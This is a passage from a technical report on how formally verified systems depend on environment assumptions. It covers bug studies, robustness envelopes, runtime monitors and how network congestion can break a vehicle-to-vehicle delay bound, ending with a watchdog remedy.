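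For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. But finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems in eight months is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. The study is weaker evidence about how bugs are distributed in verified software generally, because it covers three prototypes and excludes bugs in the operating system and hardware.

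### What testers have found since

Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* describes nine years of experience with HACL*, a cryptographic library with about 135,000 lines of code generated from a verified source and 1,800 lines of additional C code. The project twice found errors in its specifications. More often, users found bugs in the additional code, such as errors in handling byte order (the order in which a computer stores the bytes of a number). These bugs appeared on types of computer that the project's automatic tests did not cover.

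Byte order also caused one of the thirteen vulnerabilities that Kobeissi reports. That vulnerability made the messaging service Signal fail to decrypt some data. Four of the thirteen were in the verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof about how the library converts data to bytes. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed in how clearly they documented what the proofs cover and whether they reran the proofs automatically.

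The compression program with a Lean proof failed because of an assumption about its input. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the program's unverified file-reading module used the size stated in an archive's header without checking it. A 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory. Automated tests also exposed a bug in FSCQ, a verified file system, that could leave files in a wrong state after a crash.

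### Calculating how far the environment may deviate

Testers can try only some of the ways an environment might deviate from its model, but if the model is small enough, a program can find all the deviations that the system tolerates. Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020), in *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, define a system's robustness as the largest set of deviations from the expected environment under which the system still has the required property. Their program computes the weakest sufficient assumption, with a method like the one used for the taxiing aeroplane, and then obtains the robustness by removing the behaviour that the original environment model already allowed.

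One study compared two ways of sending messages over an unreliable channel. The naive protocol assumes a perfect channel. The Alternating Bit Protocol labels messages alternately 0 and 1 and resends each until an acknowledgement with the same label arrives. Inputs and outputs must alternate, so the sender may accept a new message only after the receiver has delivered the last one.

The naive protocol tolerated four classes of deviation, all involving a wrong label. The team had expected it to tolerate none, but the property does not constrain labels. The Alternating Bit Protocol tolerated 107 classes, 99 of which involved lost, repeated or mislabelled messages. In the other eight, the sender received an acknowledgement that the receiver had never sent, a deviation that the protocol was not previously known to tolerate.

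These results concern safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. If the channel loses every message, inputs and outputs never occur in the wrong order, so the property holds even though nothing arrives. A follower that tolerates lost messages in this sense might still never receive the message that the leader is braking.

Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, describe a deviation as a set of extra steps in the environment model. Their smallest example has an environment with three states. Event a leads from state 1 to state 2, and event b from state 2 to state 3. The controller blocks b, and the property is that a happens at most twice and b never happens. In the original environment, a happens only once, so there is some room for deviation. The calculation goes as follows:

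1. Add every possible step to the environment. Each of the two events could lead from any state to any state, which makes 18 steps, 16 of them new.
2. Combine this environment with the controller and count how often a has happened. Treat a third a as an error. New steps with b are harmless because the controller blocks them.
3. Delete new steps with a until no run can reach the error. Keep the original step from 1 to 2, because the environment could always take it.
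4. Repeat this for the other possible choices of steps to delete. Discard any result that is contained in a larger safe one.

Three results remain. Besides the harmless steps with b, the environment may gain one of these sets of steps with a:

- from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3;
- from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 2;
- from 3 to all three states, which is safe because no run reaches state 3.

Each result is a safe environmental envelope. The steps from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 2 are each safe alone, but together they form a loop in which *a* can happen forever. Engineers therefore need to know which deviations the system tolerates together, not just which are harmless one at a time.

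In this example, checking every set of new steps would mean checking 2¹⁶ (65,536) sets. The algorithm of Meira-Góes and colleagues instead considers sets of states in the combined model, of which there are at most 2⁹ (512). This maximum also grows exponentially with the size of the model.

They applied the method to a model of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed several patients with overdoses. The machine has to rotate a part called the flattener into place before it fires an X-ray beam. In the expected environment, a nurse selects a mode, presses "enter", waits for the message "beam ready" and fires. Ordinary model checking finds both the Therac-25 and the older Therac-20 safe in this environment.

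Only the Therac-20's envelope includes the case where a nurse selects the electron beam, goes back with the arrow key and changes to X-rays, because its hardware blocks the beam until the flattener is in place. With the Therac-25, the nurse can fire too early. The team changed the model of the Therac-25's software to ignore all keys from the "beam ready" message until the flattener is in place, and it then tolerated as much as the Therac-20. Since the accidents were already well known, this is evidence that the method can expose such a fault, but not that engineers would have modelled the right details beforehand.

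The method adds steps only between states and events that are already in the model. If the model had left out the arrow key, no envelope would have included it. The models also have no clocks, so they cannot distinguish a delay of 100 ms from one of 120 ms. *A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment* (Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini, 2021) takes a numerical approach and compares probability distributions of the data a system produces. One of its measures indicates how well a program has absorbed a disturbance after a given time. CMU SODA's *Behavioral Robustness of Software System Designs* also presents a technique for redesigning a system to tolerate more deviations.

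### Whether anyone can model an open environment

The developers of Verdi and Chapar misjudged networks and disks, whose behaviour is at least documented. Other drivers on the road are harder to describe. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) gives the example of a UK Highway Code rule that tells drivers not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Whether a driverless car obeys this rule depends on how the other driver reacts, so engineers have to assume something about that driver.

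*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) nevertheless proposes basing guarantees for AI on an explicit world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier has to prove that the system meets the specification in the world model. The world model is an environment model, but it may have to cover much more than a model of a road does.

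The best argument for this approach is that developers rely on beliefs about the world anyway. Those who only test their systems assume that the world will resemble the tests, often without saying in what respects. If they write their assumptions down, other people can criticise and test them. A world model can also allow for uncertainty instead of predicting exactly what will happen. For instance, the follower's designers can allow for any braking rate up to 8 m/s² without knowing how hard the leader will brake.

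Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols and apply to the physical world only through approximate models and incomplete measurements. Many of the harms people fear from AI would depend on human bodies, minds and institutions, which are far more complicated than a braking system. A more powerful prover would not solve this problem, because it would only derive more consequences from the same inadequate model.

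Supporters can reply that many useful guarantees are narrower. To prove that a car keeps its distance, engineers need to model cars and roads but not society, and they can monitor the model's assumptions in operation. They can also make the model more cautious where they are unsure. But a car that treats every car ahead as stationary is too cautious to be useful, and engineers can't allow for something they never thought of, such as Verdi running out of memory.

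The study by Fonseca and colleagues supports both sides. Experts made false assumptions even about ordinary computers, as Dickson would expect. But the team found no bugs in the protocols that the experts had proved correct, and most of the false assumptions were in small pieces of code that developers can test. These results are encouraging for systems with a clear boundary, but they are much weaker evidence about city traffic, where engineers can't test the other road users separately and then rely on them to behave the same way.

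By 2026, AI agents could write a program together with its proof, so proving is no longer the main obstacle for some software. But the proof of the compression program needs no model of the world outside the computer, and Prebet and colleagues' highway theorem covers only two cars in one lane. These results support using explicit models for narrow, measurable tasks, but they do not resolve Dickson's objection about people and institutions.

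## Building monitors that watch the assumptions in operation

Tests before release cover only the conditions engineers thought to try. To check the assumptions on a particular journey, engineers can add a monitor, a program that compares the assumptions with observations while the system runs. A monitor written by hand may check something slightly different from what the proof assumed, so researchers have developed ways to produce the monitor from the environment model itself.

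### One description for the model checker and the monitor

In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) did this for the earlier cruise control program. The program bases its decisions on four yes-or-no facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. Without assumptions, the model checker has to try all 16 combinations of these facts after each action. The two assumptions about careful drivers, that they never press both pedals at once and that they accelerate only when it is safe, rule out 6 of the 16.

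The team wrote these assumptions as a trace expression, a formula that describes which sequences of events may occur. An event is an action by the program or a change in one of the four facts. The part about the pedals works like a machine with three states: no pedal down, accelerator down, brake down. When the accelerator is down, the expression does not allow the event "the driver brakes" until the driver has released the accelerator. The team used the expression as follows:

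1. Translate it into a Java program that supplies the model checker with every combination of facts the expression allows, and no others.
2. If the verification succeeds, connect the cruise control to a simulator or a real car, and send a copy of each event to the monitor.
3. If the expression allows the event, replace the expression with one that describes what may happen next.
4. If it does not, report a violation, because the verification no longer covers this run.

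The team checked that whenever the car stops believing it is safe to accelerate, it eventually brakes or believes it is safe again. The check explored 4,906 states in about half an hour without the assumptions, and 1,677 states in about eight minutes with them. When they ran the version without the override in the simulator, the monitor reported the violation at the moment the driver accelerated in unsafe conditions.

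In the verified model, the driver never presses both pedals. If a real driver does, the monitor reports this too. The car may be in no danger, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, but the model checker never examined what the program does in that situation.

Trace expressions are hard to read, so in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) added a language that is closer to English and translates into trace expressions. They tried it on the cruise control with a different pair of assumptions, which reduced the check from 7,378 states to 2,947. The monitor took about half a millisecond per event, however long the record was.

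One of the two new assumptions is that the driver accelerates at some point before the car reaches the speed limit. But a cruise control is supposed to reach the limit without the driver's help, so this assumption can easily be false in ordinary use. The model checker could not detect this. A monitor would report a violation if the car reached the limit before the driver had accelerated. Once the driver has accelerated, the car can reach the limit any number of times without violating the assumption.

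### Stopping when an obstacle is too fast

Engineers can also monitor a measured quantity, such as a speed. Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) did this in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* for a simulated service robot that drives towards its goal while an obstacle approaches in the same lane. The robot has to be passively safe, which means that the obstacle may run into it only once the robot has stopped.

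The team described the robot and the obstacle as timed automata and verified them with the model checker UPPAAL. In the model, the obstacle can choose a new speed at every step, up to an assumed maximum. The robot brakes when the distance to the obstacle is no more than

d = vᵣt + vₒt + b

Here vᵣ is the robot's speed, t is the time it needs to stop, vₒ is the assumed maximum speed of the obstacle, and b is a buffer the team found by experiment. The robot stops in time as long as no obstacle is faster than vₒ.

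The team rewrote the models by hand as a Python program, leaving out the robot's ability to change lanes, and set the assumed maximum obstacle speed to 0.2 m/s. The monitor compares the obstacle's observed speed with this limit. If an obstacle within a certain radius exceeds it, the robot brakes to a stop. The team then varied the radius and the obstacle's real top speed, and counted collisions.

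With a suitable radius, the robot avoided some obstacles that moved faster than the speed limit assumed in the proof. It still collided with very fast ones, even when the radius was large. If the radius was too small, it collided with obstacles that stayed within the limit.

The formula helps explain these results. Suppose the robot drives at 0.5 m/s and needs one second to stop, and ignore the buffer. It needs 0.7 m to stop for an obstacle approaching at 0.2 m/s and 1.1 m for one approaching at 0.6 m/s. If the monitor reacts within a radius of 1 m, the robot can stop in time for obstacles approaching at up to 0.5 m/s, but not at 0.6 m/s. The monitor has therefore replaced the limit of 0.2 m/s with a weaker assumption. This assumption must still exclude an obstacle that keeps to 0.2 m/s until it is 0.7 m away and then speeds up, because the robot is already braking by then and cannot stop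 any sooner.

### Monitors that come with a proof

Both projects required trust in a translation. Ferrando and colleagues had not proved that the Java program means the same as the trace expression, and Aniculaesei and colleagues wrote the robot's code by hand. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead derives the monitor inside a theorem prover, which also proves that any run passing the monitor stays within the verified model.

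The main example is a water tank that holds at most m litres. A controller measures the level x and sets the flow f into the tank, in litres per second, where a negative flow drains it. The controller chooses again after at most ε seconds. It may choose any flow from −1 up to (m − x)/ε. At the highest permitted flow, the tank would take ε seconds to fill, and by then the controller has chosen again. If a 10-litre tank contains 9 litres and ε is 2 seconds, the flow may be at most 0.5 litres per second.

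After each round, the monitor has to check whether the model could have got from the previous measurements to the new ones. The new values are x⁺ for the level, f⁺ for the flow and t⁺ for the time since the controller's choice. The prover turns this question into a formula that a computer can evaluate quickly:

1. State that the model has a run from the old values to the new ones.
2. The model repeats the same round any number of times. Replace this with a single round, since the monitor checks every round separately.
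3. Replace each instruction in the model with the condition it imposes. The controller's choice becomes −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε.
4. Solve the differential equation for the water. A constant flow changes the level from x to x + f⁺t⁺.
5. Remove every condition that is always true. The conditions that remain depend on the measurements, and together they are the monitor.

The result is

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

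*Slow Down, Move Over* describes such a check as finishing a proof at run time by filling in the measured values. Deriving the formula in a prover avoids mistakes that are easy to make by hand. For example, the model sets the clock t to zero at the start of each round, so an engineer writing the formula by hand might require t⁺ = 0, even though the clock has been running since then.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts at a safe level and every pair of consecutive measurements passes, the level is safe at every measurement. Each pass means that the model has a run between the two states. These runs join into a single run of the model, which the original safety proof covers.

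Suppose the level is 9 litres, the flow is 0.5 litres per second and the next measurement comes after 1.5 seconds. The level should then be 9.75 litres. If it is 9.9, the monitor reports a violation even though the tank has not overflowed. A valve may be letting in too much water, and the proof no longer rules out an overflow.

A simpler monitor would check only whether the level is above 10 litres, but it would raise the alarm after the overflow. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, contrast this case with ordinary software, which can often stop and handle an error after a property has failed. A car cannot undo a collision, so its monitor has to check a condition that fails earlier, such as whether the gap still exceeds the stopping distance.

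ModelPlex produces three monitors, which run at different points in each round.

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks | A violation in the water tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | After the water has flowed | Whether the model can explain the new measurements | The level is 9.9 litres instead of 9.75 |
| Controller monitor | Before the command reaches the valves | Whether the verified controller could have chosen this command | At a level of 9 litres, the controller asks for a flow of 0.6 |
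| Prediction monitor | Before the command reaches the valves | Whether the system stays safe until the next choice, even if the physics deviates by a stated amount | The controller asks for 0.5, but the real flow may be 0.1 higher, so the level could reach 10.2 litres |

The controller monitor lets engineers use an unverified controller, such as a neural network. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that the monitor sits between the controller and the actuators and can block a command, in which case a safe fallback takes over. Mitsch and Platzer prove that this keeps the system safe as long as the physics follows the model, because the bad command never takes effect.

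A violation of the model is harder to recover from, because the model monitor detects it from physical effects that have already happened. In the two-car example, the leader reports its speed every 50 ms. If it brakes at no more than 6 m/s², its speed can fall by at most 0.3 m/s between reports. If two consecutive reports give 25.0 and 24.6 m/s, the leader has been braking at 8 m/s², and the monitor reports a violation. But the follower, which can brake at only 6 m/s², would have needed a gap of 19.3 m to avoid a collision. If the gap is 6.25 m and the leader keeps braking this hard, the cars collide however hard the follower brakes. A prediction monitor that allows for braking at 8 m/s² would have required the larger gap from the start.

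Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for the water tank and for models from earlier studies of cruise control, speed limits, trains and a ground robot. The safety proofs for these models have between 38 and 3,350 steps. Mitsch and Platzer's newer software produces the model and controller monitors automatically. Evaluating a monitor is fast because the computer only has to put numbers into a formula. To prevent rounding errors from turning a failure into a pass, the program calculates with small intervals that are certain to contain the true values.

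The formula still has to be compiled to machine code, and the compiler could introduce a mistake. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) used three theorem provers to extend the proof to the executable program, and tested the result on robot hardware. The remaining check in operation is whether the physical environment behaves as the model describes.

### Holds, violated or unknown

A monitor has only a finite record of what has happened so far. An assumption is violated if no continuation of the record could satisfy it, and it holds if every continuation would. In all other cases, the correct verdict is "unknown". The form of the assumption determines which verdicts are possible.

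| Assumption | When a monitor can report "holds" | When it can report "violated" |
|---|---|---|
| This message arrives within 100 ms | When it arrives in time | When 100 ms have passed without it |
| Every message arrives within 100 ms | Only when the journey is over | After the first late message |
| The operator eventually starts the mission | When the operator starts it | Never |
| Every request eventually gets a reply | Never | Never |

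The last assumption stays unknown forever if requests can keep coming, because the next one may go unanswered even if every earlier one got a reply. Engineers have to add a deadline, as with the drone operator's assumption, or find other evidence.

A monitor can also report a violation late if the assumption has no deadline. Ferrando and colleagues simulated the Mars rover Curiosity, using a model that included the assumption that the camera mast opens when commanded. Verification required such assumptions, because the model checker ran out of memory without them but finished in 51 seconds with nine of them. The team then made the mast fail. The monitor reported a violation only when the rover next tried to turn its wheels, because the trace expression required confirmation from the mast before any further action. If the rover had waited for the mast before doing anything else, the monitor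 would never have reported the failure. A missing event does not trigger a check, so the monitor needs a timer, as it does for late messages.

Many monitors have only two outputs, "violation" and "no violation", and output "no violation" for every unknown case. This makes it easy to overestimate how much evidence a "no violation" output provides. If the leader drives at a steady speed for an hour, the monitor finds no violation of the assumption that the leader brakes at no more than 6 m/s². But the leader has not braked, so the hour provides almost no evidence about how hard it brakes.

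Inexact measurements create further unknown cases. With a clock error of up to 5 ms, for example, a message with a measured delay between 95 and 105 ms may have been on time or late. Engineers have to decide in advance whether the follower may keep its short gap in such cases.

### What the measurements leave out

The proof for the water tank guarantees a safe level only at each measurement, not in between. In the earlier example, the level was 9 litres and, 1.5 seconds later, the expected 9.75. If a faulty valve could add or drain 2 litres per second, the level could have risen to almost 10.9 litres between the measurements and fallen again. The tank would have overflowed even though both measurements passed.

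To rule this out, engineers have to assume a limit on how far the real flow can deviate from the chosen one. If the flow never exceeds 0.5 litres per second by more than 0.1, the level cannot have risen above 9.9 litres. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no safety guarantee is possible without such a limit, because the system could be arbitrarily far from the model between two measurements. More frequent measurements allow a looser limit.

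The measurements may be wrong. The cruise control's monitor and controller both rely on the same software to determine whether it is safe to accelerate. If that software misses a car ahead, the controller accelerates and the monitor detects nothing wrong. The monitor can detect that the driver accelerated when the software had registered danger, but not that the software missed a danger.

No real sensor is perfect, so a monitor built from an exact model would raise constant false alarms. One solution is to include the sensor's error in the model. Mitsch and Platzer also verify a version of the tank in which the measured level may differ from the true one by up to u litres. The controller then has to leave u litres of extra room. If u is 0.1 and the measured level is 9 litres, the controller may choose a flow of at most (10 − 9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.45 litres per second. In return, the monitor accepts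 any measurement that is consistent with the model and an error of at most u litres.

This makes the limit u another assumption, and the level sensor alone cannot fully confirm it. Sudden jumps may reveal a fault, but readings that are always half a litre too low can fit the model perfectly. Mitsch and Platzer describe this as the main difficulty of monitoring with imperfect sensors, because the monitor has to draw indirect conclusions about values it cannot measure. A second sensor helps because if the two readings differ by more than 2u, at least one sensor has exceeded its limit. However, both sensors may still be wrong by the same amount when their readings agree.

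The follower in the two-car example has an especially serious problem of this kind because it has no distance sensor and can observe the leader only through the leader's own messages. A monitor can detect forged messages if the reported positions do not match the reported speeds, but not if the messages are consistent with each other, so it can never confirm that the assumption of truthful messages holds.

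### Combining the confidence of several monitors

When an assumption cannot be observed directly, a monitor can estimate the probability that it holds. A guarantee usually depends on several assumptions, so engineers then need to combine several such estimates. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, propose a method with three steps:

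1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write down a logical formula over them that is sufficient for safety, such as "A₁ and A₂".
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and calibrate it.
3. Combine the outputs with a function that suits the formula.

A monitor is calibrated if its outputs match real frequencies. Of all the moments when it outputs 0.8, the assumption should hold in 80%. Ruchkin and colleagues measure the average error as

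ECE = E[ |Pr(A | M) − M| ]

where M is the monitor's output, Pr(A | M) is how often the assumption A really holds at that output, and E is the average over all outputs. They also measure the largest amount by which the output exceeds the real frequency, because overconfidence is more dangerous than a false alarm. To calibrate a monitor, they fit a curve to a set of past outputs for which they know whether the assumption held.

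The simplest way to combine the monitors' confidence for "A₁ and A₂" is to multiply their outputs, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. A weighted average is less suitable because, with outputs of 0.99 and 0.1, equal weights give about 0.55, although the probability that both assumptions hold cannot exceed 0.1. The team also tried squaring the product to make it more cautious, and tried logistic regression and Bayesian updating, which learn from joint records of both monitors.

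For the product, they prove that the average error is at most the larger of 4e₁e₂ and

√(Var M₁ · Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are the largest calibration errors of the two monitors, and Var is the variance of their outputs. If both errors are 0.05 and both standard deviations are 0.2, the limit is about 0.14. The proof has three further conditions:

- For any given combined confidence, whether one assumption holds must not depend on whether the other does.
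- Once a monitor's own output is known, the combined confidence must add no information about its assumption.
- The variance of each monitor's output must not increase when the combined confidence is known.

Ruchkin and colleagues say that in their experiments the first condition was approximately true and the third always held, although the third is hard to prove.

If the first condition fails, the direction of the error depends on the formula. Suppose two monitors each output 0.9. For "A₁ and A₂", the product is 0.81. If a single cause always violates both assumptions, the true probability is 0.9, so the product is too low. If the violations never coincide, the true probability is 0.8, so the product is slightly too high. The danger is greater for "A₁ or A₂", as when a car has two radios and needs only one of them. Assuming independence gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. But if the same congestion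 delays both radios, the true probability is 0.9, and the risk of failure is ten times the monitor's estimate.

The team tested the method on two simulated systems, both controlled by neural networks. The first is a car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to gain speed on the opposite slope. The car is safe if it reaches the top within 110 steps. One assumption concerns the starting position and the sensor noise. The other is that the car and its sensors behave as in the model, which includes only the gentler of two possible hills. The team recorded 2,002 runs.

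The second system is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. It counts as safe at a given moment if it stays between 10 and 50 m from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. One assumption concerns its position and heading, and the other requires its movement and measurements to match the model. On average, a fin got stuck in a third of the 194 runs, which broke the second assumption.

The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. The error is the average calibration error, measured against whether the system was safe. The ranking score is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen safe moment higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

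| Monitor | Car: error | Car: ranking | Underwater vehicle: error | Underwater vehicle: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.285 | 0.70 | 0.111 | 0.80 |
| Second assumption only | 0.241 | 0.67 | 0.239 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.78 | 0.107 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.74 | 0.188 | 0.81 |
| Squared product | 0.213 | 0.78 | 0.239 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.76 | 0.079 | 0.83 |
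| Bayesian updating | 0.328 | 0.76 | 0.140 | 0.92 |

Every combination of the two monitors ranked moments better than either monitor alone. For the car, the product roughly halved the error. For the underwater vehicle, the product's error was about the same as the first monitor's, and the difference is well within the variation between repeated trials. Bayesian updating ranked the underwater vehicle's moments best, but its confidence was badly calibrated for the car. Engineers who want to switch to a fallback at a fixed confidence, such as 0.9, need good calibration as well as a good ranking.

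Even a perfectly calibrated monitor of the assumptions can underestimate safety, because a system may stay safe by luck after an assumption has failed. This happened in 18% of the cases where an assumption failed for the car and 6% for the underwater vehicle. Since the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold, Ruchkin and colleagues showed that the combined monitor is no more overconfident about safety than about the assumptions.

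Ruchkin and colleagues also tried to reduce overconfidence by penalising it more heavily during calibration. For the underwater vehicle, the product then no longer overestimated safety at any level of confidence, but its average error rose from 0.107 to 0.31. For the car, the largest overestimate stayed at about 0.18 because one of the two monitors had become even more overconfident in its highest outputs. They therefore suggest using such monitors for early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

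Calibration also depends on how often the assumptions fail in the data. Suppose engineers calibrate a monitor on runs in which a third of the vehicles have a stuck fin, and for a certain pattern of readings it outputs a confidence of 0.5 that the fin is not stuck. The pattern has raised the odds of a stuck fin from 1:2 to 1:1, so it must be twice as likely with a stuck fin as without one. If only one vehicle in a hundred has a stuck fin in real use, the same pattern gives odds of 2:99, and the correct confidence is 0.98. The monitor's confidence is then too low, which only causes unnecessary alarms. If failures are more common at sea than in the simulator, its confidence is too high, and engineers cannot tell this from its output.

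## A worked example: network congestion breaks a delay bound

A late message is easier to detect than a stuck fin, because the follower needs only a clock and a timestamp. But the follower has to respond within a fraction of a second, and many causes of the delay are outside both cars.

### How congestion makes messages late

Messages queue whenever they reach a transmitter faster than it can send them. In the simplest textbook model, messages arrive at random at a base station, which needs a varying amount of time to send each one. The average time a message spends there is

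1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of messages the station can send per second and λ is the number that arrive. If the station can send 1,000 a second, the average is 2 ms when 500 arrive, 10 ms when 900 arrive and 100 ms when 990 arrive. A trial at half load therefore gives little idea of the delay near full load.

If more than 1,000 messages arrive per second, the queue keeps growing. At 1,050 it grows by 50 messages every second, and each adds 1 ms to the wait. After ten seconds of this 5% overload, a new message waits half a second.

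Cars that communicate directly share a radio channel. Each radio waits until the channel seems free, but if two start sending at the same moment, their messages may garble each other. On some links the sender then repeats the message, which delays it and adds traffic to an already busy channel.

Car radios also hold messages back on purpose. Under ITS-G5, a European standard for such radios, each radio measures how much of the time the channel is busy and leaves longer pauses between its own messages as this share rises. Gasco, Perrone and colleagues (2026) tested this mechanism in *A Real-Hardware Multi-Instance Evaluation of ETSI DCC*, using nine radio units that imitated a convoy of up to 24 vehicles. In their software, up to five messages of each type wait in a queue, and the radio discards any still there after 600 ms. This limit is six times the delay bound, so a radio working as designed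 could send a message that had waited 500 ms.

Suppose the leader's radio has such a queue, and the channel is so busy that the radio may send only once every 100 ms. The leader produces a message every 50 ms, so the queue soon fills. From then on, the radio discards every second new message, and each message that enters the queue waits behind four others and leaves 450 to 500 ms later. The follower still receives ten messages a second, but each describes the leader as it was about half a second earlier.

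The follower would be better off if the leader's radio dropped a waiting message as soon as a newer one was ready, as radios do in the simulations of *Congestion Control in the Cellular-V2X Sidelink* (2021). The leader's radio would still discard half its messages, but those it sent would be at most 50 ms old when they left.

### Measured delays

Solida, Cauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Insights into UDP-Based Video and Control Traffic*, measured delays between ITS-G5 units in an indoor test area. At 2 Mbit/s, the delay was nearly constant and depended mainly on the modulation, the way the radio encodes data in its signal. At 4 Mbit/s, queues built up with the slowest modulation. At 20 Mbit/s, more than any modulation could carry, queueing and competition for the channel determined the delay. Some delay curves stop abruptly at this load, probably because full buffers dropped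 packets before the team could measure them. The average delay of the messages that arrive can therefore look acceptable even when many are lost.

A network with a low average delay can also have rare long delays. *CICV5G* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports over 300,000 round-trip delays between a car and a cloud server over 5G. In areas with good coverage, the average was about 18 ms and at least 90% were 25 ms or less, but the longest was 694 ms. When the car sent 100 messages a second instead of 10 to 33, the average rose from about 18.7 to 28 ms, which the researchers attribute to queueing or retransmission.

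For this comparison, the team considered only delays below 60 ms, and they also cleaned their data before fitting probability curves to it. At the lower sending rates, the standard deviation was about 2.9 ms, so a delay of 100 ms would be 28 standard deviations above the mean. An engineer who estimated the risk from a curve fitted to such data would conclude that delays over 100 ms practically never happen, although the full data set contains one of almost 700 ms.

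*Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in Minneapolis of whether a person could drive a car remotely over ordinary mobile networks. Sensor data delay rose by about 48% when radio conditions went from good to poor, and by up to 85% when the connection switched back and forth between cells. It fell by about 36% when the radio had to retransmit less. Delays also accumulated, making later video frames more likely to miss their deadlines. Streaming a single camera worked in most situations, but the team considered the occasional long delays a safety concern. Problems showed up in the radio hardware's measurements much earlier than the video software reacted, so a follower could use such measurements as an early warning.

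Excessive traffic can break the delay bound even when every message complies with the protocol. Tine, Aldeen and colleagues measured delays of over 400 ms on commercial vehicle radios, and up to 87% fewer messages got through (*Real-World Evaluation of Protocol-Compliant Denial-of-Service Attacks*, 2025).

Ordinary traffic may rarely produce such loads. *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (2026) estimates the load from recorded vehicle movements, assuming that every vehicle has a radio. On average, the channel was busy well below 10% of the time. In the tests by Gasco and colleagues, congestion control had a noticeable effect only when the channel was busy about 50% of the time. The channel became busier where vehicles bunched together, but only briefly.

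This is good evidence that the delay bound would hold most of the time, but weaker evidence that it would hold in dense traffic, where drivers do much of their hard braking.

### Why analysing the two cars cannot exclude congestion

The design of the two cars does not determine how many other radios are nearby. The same pair might exchange messages in 40 ms on an empty road and in 500 ms in a traffic jam. Both situations fit everything the engineers know about the cars, so even a more powerful prover could not prove or disprove the delay bound from a description of the cars alone.

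The engineers can add facts about the network, such as a contract that reserves capacity for the cars. The delay bound then depends on the network operator keeping that contract. The engineers can also give messages that report braking a higher priority. ITS-G5 has four priority classes, and the leader would send a message in the highest class before its less urgent data. But in a pile-up, dozens of cars might send highest-class messages at once.

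### From a late message to a collision

Suppose congestion makes every message take 500 ms. In the worst case, the follower then starts braking 50 + 500 + 100 = 650 ms after the leader and needs a gap of 16.25 m.

The actual gap is 6.25 m, the distance that the engineers proved safe under the delay bound. The collision happens as follows:

1. For the first 0.65 s, the follower keeps driving at 25 m/s while the leader slows down. The gap shrinks by ½ × 6 × 0.65² = 1.27 m, to 4.98 m.
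2. By then the leader is 6 × 0.65 = 3.9 m/s slower than the follower. Both cars now brake at the same rate, so this difference remains constant.
3. The remaining 4.98 m is used up in 4.98/3.9 = 1.28 s.

The follower hits the leader about 1.9 s after the leader starts to brake. The leader is then travelling at 13.4 m/s and the follower at 17.3 m/s, so they collide at a relative speed of 3.9 m/s, or 14 km/h.

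A single late message would do less damage. If the next message arrives on time, the follower starts braking after 300 ms, and the cars collide at 1.8 m/s. Congestion is more dangerous because the messages after a late one are usually late too.

### A watchdog for old data

In the collision above, the message that reports the braking arrives only after 550 ms, so the follower has to react before then. The engineers can add a watchdog, a timer that triggers an action unless something resets it in time. Suppose the two cars' clocks agree and every message carries the time the leader sent it. The follower continuously calculates the age of its newest data, and the watchdog commands full braking when this age exceeds 150 ms.

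With this watchdog, a gap of 6.25 m is enough again. Suppose the leader starts to brake at time 0, just after sending a message. If a newer message arrives within 150 ms, it reports the braking and the follower brakes. If none arrives by then, the newest data is 150 ms old and the watchdog commands braking. Either way, the follower's brakes act within 250 ms.

This argument doesn't limit message delay, so it still holds if messages take 500 ms or never arrive. The new proof requires only that, at every moment, either the newest data is at most 150 ms old or the follower has commanded braking. This condition is even weaker than the earlier limit on the age of the newest message, and the follower can meet it by itself, whatever the network does. But the proof now depends on the watchdog and on the clocks agreeing, which the manufacturers can test much more thoroughly than other people's radio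 traffic.

The follower also doesn't need every message. If messages take 40 ms and one goes missing, the newest data is 140 ms old when the next message arrives, so the watchdog does not react. The engineers can raise the watchdog's limit to tolerate more missing messages, but as before, each one adds 50 ms to the limit and 1.25 m to the gap.

### A model in which any message may be late

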